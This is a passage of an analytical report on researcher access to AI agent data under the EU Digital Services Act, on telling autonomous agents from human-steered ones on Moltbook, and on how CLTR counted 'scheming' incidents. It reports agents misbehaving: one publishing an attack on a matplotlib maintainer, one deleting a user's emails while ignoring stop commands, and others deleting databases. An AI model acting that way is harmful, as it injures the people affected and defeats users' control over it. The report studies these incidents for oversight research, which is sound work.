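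Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers may ask for data that the catalogues leave out. This partly answers Wagner's complaint that outsiders could not know what to ask for. Companies must also supply documentation, including records of changes to the data.

Eighty working days is about 16 weeks, slightly longer than the 103 days between the agents' first post on DseWiki and the researchers' publication. The procedure therefore suits planned studies much better than urgent investigations. Volunteers such as the Swarmchasers also cannot use it to get non-public data unless they join a research organisation.

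### Enforcement so far

The Commission has concentrated on public data. Its formal proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok all covered suspected failures to give researchers access to such data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and in October the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were in breach.

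X received the first fine under the Act, €120 million, on 5 December 2025. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists three breaches, concerning X's paid verification badges, advert archive and treatment of researchers. X's terms barred researchers from independently collecting even public information, and its formal application process hindered them further. Under the decision, platforms may not use prices to restrict research, reject people for their affiliation or location, or ban automated collection by contract, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk".

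In July 2026 the European Commission approved X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised eligible researchers free access and faster decisions, and said its terms would no longer forbid them to collect public data. *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) also reports that the board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of its provisions for an audit. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan.

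X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X in the case. If X loses, it would have to comply, but researchers have already waited more than three years since it withdrew its free service.

Researchers have waited even longer for non-public data. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after applications opened, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concerned AI features, including one of the first, which the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch announced in October 2025. It asked Google how its AI-written search summaries affected visits to other websites. The law firm Matheson noted in 2026 that the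 regulator in Ireland, where most of the designated companies are based, had not yet used its power to request data and had reportedly rejected one application. That regulator is Coimisiún na Meán.

### What researchers find once they have access

Even a company that approves every application can supply poor data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test of Meta's and TikTok's research services. They created accounts that posed as ordinary users during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and recorded everything that Instagram and TikTok sent to these accounts. They then requested the same posts through the research services.

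The Instagram data included only accounts with a minimum number of followers, and this rule alone excluded 49.35% of the posts that users had seen. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules, and the share was roughly twice as high for political posts. TikTok's data service also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends with a post. The missing pieces included labels that show how TikTok treats a post, such as whether it has reduced the post's reach.

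These gaps are a particular problem for safety research because removed posts are more likely than others to have been harmful. An AI developer could create the same bias if it gave researchers only sessions that had passed its own filters, or deleted an agent's logs after suspending the account behind it. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gaps only because they had collected their own data, which is a strong argument for protecting independent collection even where an official service exists. Under X's plan, researchers will no longer breach its terms by collecting data, but X can still try to block them by technical means.

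Donated sessions could serve the same purpose for agents. If 500 people gave researchers their session logs and permission to find the matching records in a developer's dataset, the researchers could count how many records were missing and see what the others left out. This would catch an error like the one in Facebook's dataset, though it would not produce a representative sample of users.

### Whether these rights reach AI agents

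On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot it had placed under these rules, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers therefore cannot yet use Article 40 to obtain its data as of early December. Peers's summary, updated in October, lists no designations after those made in August, none of which covers a standalone agent such as Claude Code.

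It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the Act has no category for large AI services, so the Commission had to classify ChatGPT by its search function. That function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but they expect this to become clear only as the Commission supervises the company. The same argument might extend to ChatGPT's agent functions, particularly when an agent searches the web.

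The right to public data would help little here, because almost nothing that an agent does inside ChatGPT is public. Researchers would need non-public data and would have to connect their question to one of the listed risks. An agent that leaks personal information affects a fundamental right, and one that falsely reports a completed purchase could raise a consumer protection question. An agent that deletes a failing test is harder to connect to a listed risk. OpenAI's European company is based in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán would probably decide whether to grant access. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* guidance asks applicants to check first whether public data would be enough.

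None of this would have given researchers access to OpenAI's logs in the wiki case, because those agents were not providing a service to the public. The threshold of 45 million users makes sense for a platform whose influence grows with its audience, but it is a poor guide to the risk from agents. For example, the number of people who use ChatGPT had no bearing on the breach of Hugging Face.

Article 40 may be more practical for studying agents on the sites they visit. Reddit was designated on the same day as ChatGPT, and other designated sites include X, LinkedIn, Booking.com and the fashion retailer Zalando. Under the detailed rules, researchers can request data such as records of moderated content and accounts. A researcher could ask Reddit for the accounts it had removed as automated, with the dates and reasons, and look for signs of agents among them. The study would still need a link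 to a systemic risk, such as agents spreading false claims before an election. It would cover only what agents did on Reddit, but the evidence would not come from the agents' own developer.

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. It lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints, so the Commission decides who gets access. In the United States, senators have repeatedly introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give approved researchers access to platform data, but Congress has not passed it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, but it gives researchers no right to the underlying logs.

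### Where agents differ from platforms

Facebook stores and ranks posts and records who sees them, so one company holds most of what a researcher needs. An agent's record is usually split among several parties, as with HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models. If a Breeze agent emailed customers the wrong price, a researcher with a right to only OpenAI's data could not tell whether the business that configured the agent had caused the error. The developer of a model that anyone can download and run may have no record at all.

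Agents' logs are also far more private than posts on X, which people chose to publish. Someone who gives an agent access to a mailbox has not chosen to publish its contents, and neither have the people who wrote to it. Removing names would not be enough, because source code can identify the company that owns it, and an unusual legal dispute can identify the parties. This is a serious reason to doubt that researchers could ever receive large collections of agent sessions as they once received tweets.

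Agents are easier to study than platforms in one respect. Only Meta can change a real Facebook user's feed, but anyone who can pay for a released model can run it on a thousand invented tasks. A researcher can therefore test a suspected cause without the developer's cooperation, until the developer withdraws the model or closes the account. But researchers can't reproduce the mix of tasks that real users supply, so they have no good substitute for the developer's logs when studying real use.

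AI developers have much the same conflict of interest as Meta over access to their data. Meta's data could damage the company, and a developer's logs could reveal failures that drive away customers or bring in regulators.

### Weighing a right of access to agent data

Companies have good reasons for some limits on access. Logs contain private information and can reveal how an agent got around a restriction, which could help attackers before the developer fixes the flaw. Raw reasoning text is commercially valuable because competitors could use it to train their own models. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show that even a summary of how a company uses its models can contain information the company would rather keep from rivals.

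But the platform cases give reasons to examine such claims individually. Facebook cited an FTC order to justify what it had done, but the FTC said the order did not require it. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X claimed confidentiality while selling equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. A regulator could ask an AI company whether it already shares the same records with contractors or business customers. If it does, the regulator could then ask which safeguards researchers would need to match.

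Researchers want access mainly because they can't otherwise check a developer's published figures, and because no developer can compare its agents with a rival's. Much of this work doesn't require them to take any text away. A researcher could define what counts as a broken instruction, and the developer could apply that definition to a random sample of sessions and share only the totals. Approved outside staff could then check the result by reading a few hundred of the sessions in a secure environment. This arrangement would leave customers' files with the developer but give the researcher control of the definition, which can affect the measured rate of broken instructions as much as the agents' behaviour does.

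The case for a legal right of access is strongest for totals like these, because they barely affect users' privacy and outsiders can't produce them any other way. Companies might object that the number of sessions reveals how well a product is selling, but they could give that number to a regulator and publish only the rate with its margin of error. The case is weaker for full sessions, which should require a specific purpose and a secure environment. It is weakest for a general right to raw reasoning text, since a single leak could do lasting commercial damage. But if agents have entered somebody else's system, the owner's interest in knowing why should usually outweigh the developer's wish to keep the agents' reasoning secret, though an independent investigator could read it on the owner's behalf.

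A right of access could also make the evidence worse, because a developer that expects researchers to request its logs has a reason to keep fewer of them. Under Article 40, a company can answer that the data does not exist. Any such law for agents would therefore need to require developers to keep certain records for a fixed period, which would conflict with some developers' promises to business customers to delete data quickly. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to keep counts and records of serious incidents for longer than records of ordinary sessions. They would also have to decide which companies the requirement covers, and a threshold based on the number of users would again miss agents that a developer runs only for itself.

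## Establishing that an action came from an agent, and whose

Even a complete platform record shows only which account acted. Before anyone can be held responsible for an agent's action, a researcher has to find out whether an agent or a person acted, which model was running, what scaffold and instructions it had, who operated it, and whether the operator asked for the behaviour. A firm answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. On DseWiki, visits from OpenAI's network pointed to the company but did not show which model was running or what instructions it had.

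Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, illustrates the difficulties. Its posts are public and many researchers have studied them, but the researchers disagree about how many came from agents acting alone.

### What early studies of Moltbook assumed

Moltbook works like Reddit, with topic-based communities, comments and votes. Its agents run on OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold used in *Agents of Chaos*. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments from 184,909 active agents up to 6 October 2026. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%.

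The first studies mostly described what the agents wrote. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* sorted 106,136 English-language posts from roughly the first week into six themes, including identity and consciousness, and found that agents seldom returned each other's comments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumed that no human users were involved, but *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged that people might have written some of the posts. Meanwhile, posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared hostility to humanity became international news.

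Within days there was reason to doubt that agents were behind all the activity on Moltbook. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reported that anyone on the internet could read and alter the site's database, and that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script (Fortune, 2026). The ratio of 88 agents per person doesn't show who wrote the posts, though, because it describes registrations, and most registered agents never posted.

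### Telling agents from people by their timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for a sign of human involvement that did not depend on how an account described itself. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, which for Moltbook initially meant at least four hours between visits. The agent reads the site, decides whether to post and goes dormant until the next visit. A person, by contrast, can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore expected evenly spaced posts from agents left alone and irregular ones from agents that people were prompting. The method has four steps:

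1. Take each account with at least five posts and put its posts in order. Leave out comments, because a mention by another user can trigger a reply at any time.
2. Calculate the gaps between posts, discarding any under one second as duplicates.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation.
4. Label the account autonomous if the coefficient is below 0.5, human-influenced if it is above 1.0, and ambiguous if it falls in between.

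Suppose account A posts at gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and account B at gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 12, 0.5 and 7 hours. Both gaps average four hours, but the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.2 for A and about 1.2 for B.

Li applied the method to 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first fourteen days. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. The remaining 46,094 accounts had posted too little to classify, so the human-influenced group makes up just under 10% of all accounts. The label "human-influenced" is also broad, covering both a person who writes a post word for word and an operator who merely tells an agent to post now.

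Li then traced six kinds of post that had attracted attention, and none began with an account in the autonomous group. The earliest posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all came from irregular accounts. But Li identified the earliest posts by keyword search. For consciousness, the keywords included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Thousands of later posts about machine consciousness probably did not descend from that post.

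### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Irregular timing could have causes other than people, so Li looked for independent evidence. Neither promotional language in an account's posts nor the characteristics of its owner's X account were related to its timing. The main support therefore comes from a shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline on 31 January because of the security breach and came back on 3 February. (Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.) The site had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that people who were actively running their agents would return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

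This is weaker support than it looks. Scheduled agents also needed an owner to reconnect them, so a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention, not that the owner wrote the posts. Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents resuming before people did. The two explanations contradict each other, yet Li treats both results as confirmation.

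The shutdown may also have distorted the measure. An agent with 19 gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one gap of 68 hours would have a coefficient of about 1.9, which is firmly in the human-influenced group. Li's description of the method includes no correction for this. Accounts that came back within six hours had probably been active before the shutdown, so many of them would look irregular regardless of who was posting.

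Another disruption came two days later, on 5 February, when Moltbook changed the interval between visits in its instructions to agents from four hours to 30 minutes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) identified the change by comparing archived copies of the instructions. An agent that followed both schedules exactly, with 10 gaps of four hours and 40 of 30 minutes, would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.2.

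An agent on an undisturbed schedule still posts at uneven intervals, because it decides at each visit whether to post. If it posts with probability *p* at each visit, independently of earlier visits, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*). To fall below 0.5, it has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on a quarter of them scores about 0.87 and counts as ambiguous, even though no human has intervened. The 15.3% therefore probably underestimates the share of agents that were acting alone.

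The method can also mistake human-prompted posts for autonomous ones. Li acknowledges that an operator could send prompts at regular intervals to imitate a schedule. Nor can the method distinguish manipulation from an owner testing an agent or staging a performance. Li did establish that posts on Moltbook could not be assumed to be the work of autonomous agents, although headlines about machine religions had presented them that way.

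### Estimates that rest on opposite assumptions

Zerhoudi and colleagues read irregular timing as a sign of automation. Of the 100 most active accounts still posting in early March, they found that 99 were irregular, acting in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. One had made 58,995 posts and comments a median of 0.012 seconds apart, faster than any person could type. These intervals include comments, which Li left out, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show that a script can produce a high coefficient.

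*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) also treats speed as suspicious. It labels accounts "puppets" if they post in bursts less than a second apart, repeat near-identical text, post in extreme volume or act in synchrony with others. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) relies on posting patterns and on what owners disclose in profiles. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried Li's test and another one on agents from the first week to see whether human-run accounts had distorted their results.

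| Study | Sign used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Irregular gaps between posts | 54.8% of accounts with five or more posts human-influenced |
| *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* | Posting patterns and profiles | 15–20% of active posters partly steered by people |
| Luo and colleagues | Li's test, and a separate test | 20.1% and 8.8% possibly human-controlled |
| *Topological collapse* | Bursts, repeated text, volume, synchrony | 66.1% of 174,458 accounts labelled puppets |

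Averaging these percentages or picking the middle one would be a mistake, because the studies partly measure different things. A script can post in bursts without a language model deciding anything, and a person can steer an agent that posts exactly on time. The studies also lack any set of accounts whose true status is known. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one, because Moltbook does not check.

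Researchers could check these tests better by registering their own agents, leaving half alone and prompting the other half by hand, then counting each test's mistakes on both groups. Li suggests an experiment of this kind. Until somebody does it, a paper about "agent behaviour" on Moltbook should at least report whether its findings hold without the accounts that each test flags.

### Which model, and whose instructions

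Some agents name their model when they introduce themselves. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes a search for such names in the introductions of 10,465 Moltbook agents. The search labelled 35.1% of them, but 2,359 of those named only OpenClaw, which can run on many models. Only about 13% of all the agents were labelled with a model family, mostly Claude. Some of these labels may be wrong, since an agent that mentions Claude may simply be writing about it. Operators can also change the model behind an account. A comparison of Claude and GPT agents on Moltbook would therefore rest on a small, self-selected group.

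The scaffold is easier to identify than the model, but knowing that an agent runs on OpenClaw reveals little about what it has been told to do. Some of its instructions come from the operator. These are usually private, and the most important are in a file called SOUL.md, which sets out the agent's personality and beliefs. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that an operator can write such files to produce spam or manipulation, in which case a harmful post reflects the operator's choice more than the agent's.

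Moltbook's instructions to agents are public, so researchers can study their effects from outside. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the instructions in 41 archived snapshots and compared agents' behaviour before and after each. When the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of actions in that period fell from 32.91 to 3.96. Around 1 March, the site told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%, though the data end only a few days later.

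Behavior prompted by shared instructions can easily be mistaken for a spontaneous trend. Before the shutdown, about 17% of posts used the phrase "my human" or something close to it. Li found that the phrase probably came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Readers unaware of those instructions could take the phrase as a sign that agents had developed a common way of thinking about their owners. A researcher who sees thousands of agents do the same thing should check whether they have all read the same text before looking for an explanation in the models.

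### Which operator

Moltbook asks owners to claim an agent by posting a message from an X account. The site's rule of one agent per person depends on this step, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). Luo and colleagues found a linked X account for 84.9% of the 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February. But an X account is easy to create. Of the 18,651 owner accounts that Li examined, 30.9% had no followers, and some of these probably existed only to register agents.

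Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X and compared topics, values, emotions and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled strangers. On a measure of similarity in meaning, true pairs averaged 0.287 and random pairs 0.205. This is good evidence that the links are mostly genuine and that agents pick up something from the people who use them. The measure would not help much in finding the owner of an unlinked agent, because the scores of true pairs vary by far more than the difference between the two averages.

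Timing sometimes shows that several accounts are coordinated. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person controlled all four. The accounts were clearly coordinated, but Li concedes that they may have had several operators, because their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts.

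### Whether the operator asked for it: the matplotlib case

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it. The account responded with a link to a blog post that attacked him for prejudice. On 12 February, Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed a row of crustacean emoji in the account's profile, a common sign of an OpenClaw agent. He also judged the agent autonomous enough to have reacted to the rejection by itself.

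Shambaugh initially described the attacker as an agent of unknown ownership that had acted autonomously. He had good evidence that an agent had written the text. The code, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the public evidence left open whether anyone had asked for the attack, because an agent acting on its operator's orders would have left the same traces.

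The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the agent's SOUL.md in the last part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not back down when it was right. It contained no instruction to attack anyone and included a rule against being offensive. The operator claimed to have supervised the agent very little, sending messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", and to have read the attack only after it appeared. The operator then told the agent to be more professional and left it running for six days.

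Without the instructions in SOUL.md, readers could suppose that an ordinary coding agent had attacked a maintainer merely over a rejected contribution. With them, the attack looks like a foreseeable result of telling an agent to be combative and then not watching it. The operator bears much more responsibility in that version, even if they never ordered the attack. The instructions also affect what a safety researcher should test, because the behaviour might be reproducible with this SOUL.md but never appear with OpenClaw's default personality.

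Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. To support the last possibility, he cited Li's study as estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. But Li's figure is a share of frequently posting accounts, not of all activity, and it includes agents that people merely prompted. Shambaugh noted that he was unsure what kind of human involvement the figure covered.

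Much of the case for the 75% still depends on the word of the operator, who is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their own part. The agent had published a nearly identical copy of its SOUL.md, but the operator could post to the same blog, so the two copies are not independent evidence. The operator's statement also includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the surrounding sentences suggest that they left out a "not".

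It is also unclear who wrote the instructions. OpenClaw lets agents edit their own SOUL.md, and the operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. Some lines contain spelling mistakes, which suggests a human author, while others read like AI prose. An agent that had gradually made itself more combative would be more worrying for safety than an operator with poor judgement. A dated history of the file would settle who wrote the instructions, and the operator's full message log would show whether anyone ordered the attack. Each model provider could supply only part of the record, because the operator had switched between models from several companies.

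### Names, addresses and puzzles

Stronger identification would have to be in place before anything goes wrong. The simplest kind is the name that browsers and other programs send with every request to a website, which an agent can use to declare itself. But any program can send any name, and most products in the AI Agent Index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

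A network address is harder to fake, but it identifies only whoever runs the network. For almost all the DseWiki edits, that was Microsoft. An agent that works on its user's own computer has the same address as the user.

To check that an AI was posting, Moltbook began requiring agents on 25 February to solve a mathematical puzzle before a new post became publicly visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts flagged as spam then rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The site had loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it did not stop spam. It also could not have answered Li's question, because a person who wants to pass as an agent can give the puzzle to a language model and then post whatever they like.

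### Signed requests

A digital signature is much harder to forge than a name. The company behind an agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, and the signature covers the site's address and the time. The site uses the published key to check that the signature is genuine and recent. Someone who copies the agent's name cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

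Signed requests rely on HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, is developing a version for automated visitors called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI has signed ChatGPT Agent's requests since 2025, and Cloudflare can check such signatures for the websites it serves.

A valid signature is strong evidence of which service sent a request. It doesn't identify the user or the instructions, and it may not identify the model. A missing signature is much less informative, because signing is voluntary. Voluntary signing also makes it hard to estimate what share of agent traffic is signed, because a website can't count the unsigned agents it mistakes for people.

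Signatures would have made little difference in either of this section's main cases. OpenClaw agents usually run on their operators' own machines, with no company to sign for them. They post to Moltbook and GitHub through accounts and access keys, and anyone who holds the key can post as the agent. Signatures could have helped more in the wiki case. If OpenAI had signed everything that left its training and test systems, and DseWiki's server had recorded the signatures, the moderator who found the posts in June could have learned whose they were. A developer could adopt this signing policy without waiting for other companies or the rest of the web.

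### Identifiers for individual agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes three measures: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. An identifier could come with details such as the agent's developer and user. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, with information that others can look up before they interact with that instance.

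It makes sense to identify each agent instance, because two agents on the same model can have different tools, instructions and operators. If the identifiers also showed which agents shared an operator, a researcher studying Moltbook could avoid counting one operator's dozens of agents as independent participants. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reports that a network called AIBSN already runs a registry of agent identities. But the people investigators most want to find have the least reason to register, and anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware can start an agent without permission.

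An identifier also doesn't show whether the operator asked for an action, which is the strongest reason to combine identifiers with logs. In the matplotlib case, an identifier might have led Shambaugh to the operator on the first day, but he would still have needed the instructions and messages to know what the operator had told the agent to do.

### The cost in privacy

A permanent identifier would let websites follow a person through their agent. Someone might use the same agent to compare clinics, look for a divorce lawyer and apply for jobs. If the agent showed one identifier everywhere, sites that pooled their records could connect all three, even without knowing the person's name. People can clear the cookies that advertisers use to track them, but they could not clear an identifier that sites require.

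On Moltbook, each agent was publicly linked to its owner's X account. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents they studied there had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, including their occupation, health and finances. Any reader could connect these details to a particular account, and often to a named person.

An agent could provide most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by showing each site which product it is and a random number that differs from site to site. The site could then block or report one misbehaving agent, but it could not use the number to match its records with those of other sites. The company that runs the service would keep the link between the number and the operator, and would reveal it only in an investigation with a legal basis. People who run their own agents would need somebody else to keep this link, or sites might turn their agents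 away.

Whoever keeps the links between agents and their owners holds a sensitive record of where people's agents have been. That record could leak, as Moltbook's database did with more than 35,000 email addresses. The keeper may also be the party under investigation. When the agents belong to the developer, as they did on DseWiki, an outside body should hold the link, because the developer has the most to lose from disclosing it.

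## Measuring how often something happens: a worked example and its sources of error

Once researchers can recognise an agent's misbehaviour, they usually want to know whether it is becoming more common. The Loss of Control Observatory tries to measure this from public posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the method in *Scheming in the wild* and report 698 incidents in five months, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first. They published their search terms, scoring instructions and rules for removing duplicates, so readers can work out how each step affects the result.

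### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

CLTR searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggests scheming (such as "bypass") or a strong reaction (such as "yikes"), and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The researchers added the last requirement to find transcripts, because a user's claim is weak evidence without one.

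A cheap language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep doubtful cases. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored each post from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and grouped those about the same event.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
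| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.49% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

The score follows a written rubric, shortened here.

| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Irrelevant, an ordinary error, or a claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence and an innocent explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
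| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The rubric combines the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour into one score, so a 5 can mean well-documented minor behaviour or poorly documented serious behaviour. CLTR meant the scores as a guide to what to investigate first, but the headline count includes every incident that scored 5 or higher, and almost three-quarters of those scored exactly 5. If the model scored every incident one point too high, only 182 would remain in the count.

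The single 8 went to the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, a case in which the operator's part is still uncertain.

### Counting each incident once

One incident, in which an OpenClaw agent cleared out hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring commands to stop, accounts for 112 of the 895 posts. Counting posts would therefore have measured the popularity of stories like this one as much as agents' behaviour.

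CLTR removed duplicates in three stages. Software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which left 809 groups. It then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their wording was at least slightly similar, which reduced the total to 690. A final review of every group with three or more posts split some and merged others, bringing the total to 698.

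The final review corrected one clear mistake. The software had merged six posts about Claude deleting data, although they described six separate accidents, including one that deleted a database and another that deleted a Downloads folder. But the review also split five posts about Replit, a coding service, into five incidents. The appendix describes two of these posts as being about the same deleted production database, two as being about the same wiped codebase, and the fifth as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. Two incidents would be a more sensible count. The appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for this "manual review", so a model may have contributed to the split.

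Three extra incidents make little difference to a total of 698. The dates are a bigger concern, because CLTR dates an incident by when somebody posted about it. A burst of people retelling old stories would therefore look like a burst of new misbehaviour. The database deletion, for example, appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, almost three months before the study period began.

### What 52 posts can validate

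To test the scoring, two expert reviewers applied the rubric to 52 posts. CLTR measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one. The reviewers' kappa was 0.70. Nine language models then each scored the same posts three times, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the reviewers' combined score, with a kappa of 0.77.

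Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the model agreed with the reviewers' average score better than the reviewers agreed with each other. This comparison favours the model, because an average of two people's scores has less random error than either score alone. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation and the reviewers' errors are independent, a third reviewer of the same quality would agree with the average of the first two at about 0.70/√0.85, or 0.76. Opus did about as well as this additional expert would have. That is a good result, but some of it may be luck, because CLTR picked the best of nine models on the same posts it used to report the score.

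The test also provides little evidence that the count is accurate. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for, whereas only about one in 205 screened posts in the real data scored 5 or more. And kappa measures how close the scores are across the whole scale, so a model that gave a 5 to every post that deserved a 4 could still have a high kappa while greatly inflating the number of incidents.

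At least once, the model broke its instruction to give 0 to any post without a transcript, accepting a post whose evidence was an email exchange. CLTR judged that case authentic, so the error did no harm, but it shows that the model doesn't always follow strict scoring rules. MIT has the same concern because its incident tracker relies on language models to classify reports. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

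### How a small error becomes a large one

If Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted 0.3% of the 183,420 screened posts, about 550 of the 895 accepted posts, or roughly three in five, would be mistakes. That error rate would be excellent in most settings, but genuine cases are so rare here that the mistakes would outnumber them.

The 52 validation posts are too few to rule out an error rate of 0.3%. Even if all of them had deserved rejection and the model had rejected every one, the 3/*n* rule for rare events would only show that the error rate was below about 5.8%. Ruling out 0.3% would take about 1,000 posts that deserved rejection, and the model would have to reject them all.

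Missed cases could cause errors just as large. If 0.3% of the posts the model rejected were genuine, it missed about 550. The screening model discarded another 3.2 million posts, and if one in every 10,000 of those was genuine, that would add 321 missed cases. CLTR reports no test of the screening stage.

To estimate how many of the 895 accepted posts are mistakes, people could judge a random 200 of them without seeing the scores. If they rejected 20, about 10% of the accepted posts would be mistakes, give or take four percentage points. A second random sample, from posts that scored 3 or 4, would give an idea of how many genuine cases scored just below the cutoff.

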